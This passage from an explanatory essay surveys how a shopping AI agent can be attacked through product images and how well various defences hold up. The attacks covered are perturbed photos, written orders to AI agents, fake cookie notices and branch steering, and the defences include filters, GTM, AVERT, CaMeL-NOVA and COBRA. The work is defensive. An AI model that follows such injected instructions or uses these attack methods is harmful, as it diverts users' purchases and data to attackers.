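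Deceptive designs can also look like part of an ordinary website. *SusBench* (2025) added them to real sites, and only 4 participants (13.8%) later said they had suspected that the designs were part of the study. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attacks with ordinary-looking pop-ups beat the automated defences about 92% of the time.

*MIRAGE* (2026), which describes attacks on phone agents through content that users post, tested a small vision-language model as a detector. When asked whether a screen was authentic, the model blocked 58.7% of the attacked screens but also 36.5% of the clean ones. Requiring much higher confidence before blocking lowered these rates only to 47.2% and 33.3%. The false alarm rate on Spotify screens was 70%.

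In our shop, the best person to check a photo is probably a moderator who sees it before it goes online, because the shopper may never look at the page. The moderator could reject a photo covered in coloured blotches, but would also reject some photos from honest sellers with bad cameras, and would have no reason to reject a clear photo of the wrong product.

### Telling the filter what the user wants

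If the filter knows the task, it can throw away much more. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, worked out how much a compressor has to keep. For a single classification task, it needs to keep only the predicted label. For a whole group of tasks, the minimum average number of bits is

H[M(X)],

where M gives two inputs the same value exactly when no task in the group has to tell them apart, and H is the entropy, the average information in that value. Recording 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits, for example. If every task depends only on the number of heads, about 6 bits are enough. A compressor based on this idea made ImageNet pictures over 1,000 times smaller than JPEG did, without reducing classification accuracy.

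Choosing one of five products takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A filter could pass on just the product number, but it would have to read all five cards and make the choice itself, so the seller would attack the filter instead. Limiting the agent to a few possible actions therefore doesn't reduce how much the filter has to read. Restricting the agent to choosing among five products does stop it from emailing the user's address to a stranger, but a seller who only wants it to choose the wrong product can still attack it.

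As a compromise, the filter can pass on only a product type and a price for each card. With 1,000 possible types and a million possible prices, each card needs about 30 bits and the page about 150, compared with 12 million for the raw pixels. These fields can't hold a written instruction, so this is the strongest of the replies against typographic injection.

The filter does less against a perturbation. If the seller can make its classifier mistake a mug for a kettle, the filter puts "kettle" in the product field and passes the error to the agent. The compressor that Dubois and colleagues built is also a neural network, and they didn't design it to resist attacks. The fields also have to suit the request. Type and price aren't enough if the user asks for a blue kettle with a locking lid, and an agent often discovers what it needs only while browsing. Adding fields to cover these details gives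 the seller more to alter.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) found that adding random noise to uploaded images weakened an attack but noticeably reduced image quality. A shop could show human customers the original photo and give only the agent a filtered copy, but the agent would still lose detail.

### Raising the cost

Most attackers seem to prefer methods that take little effort. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional scans for prompt injections. They confirmed about 15,300, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so they wouldn't appear in the screenshots a filter checks. In tests, 13 models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time.

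This supports the reply that a filter is worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. But Khodayari and colleagues searched text for known phrases, so they couldn't have found perturbations, words inside pictures or reworded instructions. The site's own operator wrote roughly 81% of the injections in their main sample, so the sample is a poor guide to what dishonest sellers do.

The cost of an attack protects the shop only while it exceeds the seller's expected gain. Suppose each diverted sale earns the seller £5 and 10,000 agents visit the page. If the attack works 80% of the time, the seller earns £40,000. A filter that cuts the success rate to 10% reduces this to £5,000. The seller still profits if preparing the photo costs £500, because that cost is paid once and the same photo can be used for every visitor.

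### A false price

To judge a filter fairly, a developer has to separate its failures from ordinary deception. It helps to ask what a careful person who believed the page would choose. In the table, the user wants the cheapest kettle, and the seller's product is either a mug or an overpriced kettle.

| What the seller does | Would that person choose the seller's product? | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
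| Perturbs the photo of a mug so that the agent takes it for a kettle | No | Weaken the perturbation |
| Writes an order to AI agents in the photo | No | Remove the order, if it recognises it |
| Uses a real photo of a kettle to sell a mug | Yes | Nothing, from the page alone |
| Shows £19 and charges £29 at the checkout | Yes | Nothing, from the page alone |

An attack can be hard to separate from the content an agent needs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that presented its instructions as routine follow-up work on a company restructuring and worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. OpenAI argues that filtering attacks this well developed is the same problem as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. It recommends designing the system to limit the harm when manipulation succeeds.

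The false price is the clearest case because an honest seller's page with a £19 kettle could be identical in every pixel. A filter that blocked one page would also block the other. The evidence of the lie appears only at the checkout, when the total comes to £29.

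## What to put behind the filter

Even after testing a filter, a developer has to decide what happens when it fails. With the strongest purifier, Lin and colleagues' agent still chose wrongly on about a fifth of pages when the attacker knew the filter. A second layer of defence can catch some of these failures, but only if it doesn't fail on the same attacks. Suppose the filter misses 20% of attacks and the second layer, on its own, misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that beats the second layer also beats the filter, 5% get past both, the same as with no filter. A layer that works on the same pixels as the filter probably shares some of its failures, and probably more of them than a check on the final payment would.

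### Repairs inside the model

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localization then Neutralization*, found that a perturbation's effect usually depends on a few visual tokens. When they set a short run of an attacked image's tokens to zero, the attack mostly kept working, but at a few positions its success rate dropped sharply. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find those tokens. For each visual token with vector eⱼ, it calculates

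sⱼ = the length of the gradient of ‖h‖ with respect to eⱼ,

where h is the model's last internal vector before it chooses the first word of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change to the token would affect h. GTM sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the rest. This raised the average time per answer only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

GTM cut the success rate of one group of attacks on Qwen2-VL from 90.5% to zero when the attackers didn't know about it. But when the attacker's text began with the same word as the model's normal answer, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded. This may often be the case for a shopping agent, because its commands can start with the same words whichever product it picks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave attackers who know about GTM to future work.

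The most influential tokens on a harmless page may be the ones the agent needs. On our shop page, 5% of the tokens is about 25, nearly as many as the roughly 30 in one product photo.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, try to avoid this damage by repairing only suspicious answers. Their defence works on the model's attention heads, which pass on weighted averages of vectors called values. For each head, AVERT compares the output for the current image with statistics from 273 clean images, and finds the directions in which the two differ most. It then tests the model's answer in two ways:

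1. It removes those directions from the image tokens' values and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.
2. It replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as a sum, and measures how likely the answer remains.

If either result passes a threshold, the model answers again with the directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the first answer. In one example, a perturbation made the model describe a picture as two zebras whatever the user asked. Removing the directions lowered the log-probability of the three most affected tokens by an average of 5.91, above the threshold of 3.59.

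Across four models, AVERT reduced average attack success from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, again against attackers who didn't know about the defence. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's scores on clean images, which give some idea of how well each defence preserves fine detail.

| Task | No defence | DiffPure | GTM | AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 94.5 | 12.1 | 88.7 | 94.1 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 85.8 | 17.3 | 77.2 | 85.4 |
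| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 85.1 | 39.1 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| Mixed text reading (OCRBench) | 86.1 | 47.7 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| Web pages (VisualWebBench) | 66.4 | 17.5 | 41.7 | 64.9 |

GTM lost more than a third of the score on web pages, the task closest to our agent's. AVERT kept nearly all of that score, though it did worse than GTM on OCRBench. DiffPure's losses resemble the losses Lin and colleagues saw when they shrank images, so purifying images in tiles might reduce them.

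Nguyen and colleagues also attacked AVERT with full knowledge of how it works. Perturbations computed to survive the repair succeeded 23% to 26% of the time on Qwen2-VL, with a budget of 16/255. A second attack, which also tried to pass both tests, succeeded at most 15% of the time. It did little better with no defence, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to evading the tests making the attack weaker. The search may also have got stuck before finding stronger perturbations, so 26% is a safer figure to plan with than 15%.

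A model that avoids the attacker's answer can still get the user's question wrong. AVERT recovered an acceptable answer to the user's question on 60% to 70% of attacked inputs, depending on the model. In the shop, the agent might avoid the seller's mug and still buy the wrong kettle. AVERT also roughly doubles the time each answer takes. Both defences need access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't add them.

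Another option is to retrain the vision encoder on attacked images. Schlarmann and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2024. Their training looks for the perturbation that moves an image's features furthest, then adjusts the encoder φ to reduce

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², over all δ within the budget,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The new features stay close to the old ones, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model behind it. Nguyen and colleagues note that the protection holds only for the encoder that went through this training. It also offers little against written instructions, because a useful encoder still has to pass on legible words.

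### Separating the observer from the judge

Chang and colleagues' road sign showed why a filter can't simply delete every instruction in a picture. They propose dividing the work among three calls to a model. An observer lists all the words and symbols in the image. A judge compares them with the user's request and the safety rules for the setting, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. An executor then plans the action.

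They tested this on seven models with written signs. On average, the models followed misleading signs about 2.5% of the time. Six of them followed at least 90% of the helpful signs, while DeepSeek-VL followed 38%. The judge is essential, because with only an observer, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading signs 36% of the time, compared with 5.5% with no defence. This fits the earlier finding that models follow transcribed commands more readily than the same commands in an image.

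The design did much worse against perturbations. Attackers who had the weights of the Qwen model but didn't adapt their attacks to the defence succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, compared with 3% to 8% behind JPEG compression. One likely reason is that the observer receives the same altered pixels an ordinary agent would. Separating the roles can therefore complement a filter on pixel values but can't replace one. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the design has to fool both observer and judge, but these success rates come from attacks that didn't take the design into account.

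If the judge accepts a sign as helpful, the executor follows the sign instead of the user's request. That is right for a closed road, but in a shop, a seller who can pass off a sales message as a safety notice would gain control of the purchase.

### Reading the page's structure

A browser builds each page from a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), which an agent can read instead of a screenshot. The agent then receives names, prices and buttons as text. A perturbation in a photo can't affect the agent because it doesn't receive the photo's pixels, but without them it can't tell whether the photo shows a kettle or a mug. The tree also exposes the agent to text that the browser doesn't display, where Khodayari and colleagues found most injections.

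The tree can instead serve as a cross-check on the screenshot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. An agent that tried to dismiss the notice would click through to the attacker's site. On static Google banners, the check caught the fake because the tree labelled the frame as an advertisement. It failed on HTML5 banners, which let the attacker replace that frame with one for a cookie notice. A developer can rely on the parts of the tree that the shop writes, but not on those that an advertiser or seller can fill in.

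### Fixing the plan in advance

The defences so far are meant to keep the agent's perception accurate. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits the consequences if perception fails. A planner model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns values for the program to use, but can't add steps. As with a parameterised query, the program's structure is fixed before any untrusted data arrives.

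CaMeL also checks individual tool calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares these checks with a sandbox that simply permits or forbids email. If the sandbox permits email, an injection can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data came from.

Screenshots make both parts harder, because the planner has to write its program without access to the screen, and a click at a given position might open a photo or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots, in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes branches for situations that might come up, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each step, the quarantined model describes the screen, another model call checks whether a branch's condition holds, and a fixed program takes the matching branch. These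 plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo's text tasks.

Foerster and colleagues measured how CaMeL-NOVA affects task completion on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, completed 24% of the tasks on its own. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed about 22% on the first attempt and 29% within three. These figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, lost more. Excluding those 30 tasks, it had completed 109 alone, of which CaMeL-NOVA completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. For shopping, the first attempt is the one that counts, because each attempt could result in a purchase.

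CaMeL-NOVA prevents an injection from adding a step to the plan, but it doesn't prevent what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which the attacker shows the quarantined model misleading content so that the program takes a branch the planner already wrote. The fake cookie notice works this way. Foerster and colleagues also computed a perturbation for a banner that made the model return the attacker's coordinates with a plausible explanation. The perturbed banner got past a second, independent model, even when that model was set to raise many false alarms.

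Our seller's photo is a simple case of branch steering. Any workable plan needs a step that picks the card matching the request, and the photo influences that choice.

### Limiting what each step may do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to each branch of the plan. Its system, COBRA, checks direct calls to a website's tools and the network requests that clicks produce, rather than trying to interpret the clicks themselves. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the planner sets the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. For example, a branch for posting a comment can't change an account's access keys, even on the same site.

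The benchmark covers tasks such as bank transfers and warehouse orders. Of the 74 attacks that all the systems could run, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA. None of the full set of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which blocked a legitimate action in 4 of 138 harmless runs. The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the design and learns from the agent's behaviour, but the benchmark uses prepared cases, so it is a weaker test than an adaptive search.

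COBRA's protection depends on how much information it has about the website. It blocked all 19 request-based attacks in another benchmark when it had an approved list of the site's operations. Without the list, it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, and all 14 attacks that stayed on the permitted site succeeded. A tool that crawls websites to build these lists found every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. Someone also has to review the lists and keep them up to date.

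A strong agent still completes fewer tasks in COBRA. With up to five attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop and web tasks on its own and 38.8% in COBRA. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate what will appear, and it often fails to.

When a request lacks an important value, COBRA asks the user for it. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases, and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. In a follow-up test on 11 tasks, a simulated user answered the agent's questions. When the user supplied the missing value, such as a delivery address, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks when no attack was present. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, the agent stopped every time. No attack succeeded in either case.

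### What developers report

Developers also train their models to resist injections, and the attack success rates they publish have fallen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (95% confidence). In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

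*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for that model in computer use, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. It also cites a general injection benchmark on which Google's Gemini models did worst, with attack success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts, though this comparison comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Google.

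TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI figures of 2.94% to 3.77% for its GPT-5.6 models on instructions hidden in content the agent processes. These figures are averages over sources such as emails, web pages, files and tool responses.

These averages don't give the success rate for attacks that arrive in images, which a developer choosing an image filter would need. One of Anthropic's system cards reports results for adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browser use, but doesn't report images separately, so a low browser rate could come mostly from attacks in page text. On slightly older models from both companies, the refined text that Chen and colleagues put in images had a far higher success rate than these averages.

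### Three attacks on one purchase

Suppose the user wants the cheapest kettle, and the cheapest one with an honest listing costs £25. The shopping agent has an image filter, a plan fixed in advance, and limits on where it may send data or money.

In the first attack, a perturbed photo makes the agent mistake a £15 mug for a kettle. The plan and the limits allow this purchase, because the task is to buy one product from this shop. The filter is the first defence, followed by AVERT if the developer runs an open-weight model. The user is best placed to catch attacks that get past these defences, so the agent's software can show them the seller's original photo and the total before it pays. A perturbation within 8/255 leaves a mug looking like a mug, so the user has a good chance of noticing the mistake. The software shouldn't show the agent's own description, which would also call the mug a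 kettle.

In the second attack, the photo contains a written instruction. If the instruction is to email the user's address to a stranger, the fixed plan has no such step and the limits block the destination, so the filter doesn't need to catch every wording. If the instruction is only to choose the seller's £40 kettle, the plan offers no protection, and the user may see nothing wrong with a photo of a real kettle. If the shop supplies prices in a dedicated field, ordinary code can sort the matching products by price without using a model, so the instruction can't affect which one is listed as cheapest. The model still decides which products are kettles, so the filter has to remove text from the seller's photo.

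The third attack is the false price, with £19 on the page and £29 at the checkout. Neither a filter nor a repair inside the model can catch it, so the software has to compare the checkout total with the original £19 plus any delivery charge the user has accepted. COBRA can enforce such a limit if the payment request contains the total, but Zingrillo and colleagues point out that some requests contain only product numbers. COBRA would then have to read the total from the screen, where it may confuse the shop's price with a similar-looking one in an advertisement or review. A payment card with a spending limit for this one purchase is safer. If the limit is £19 plus delivery, the bank declines a payment that includes the extra £10, whatever the page displays.
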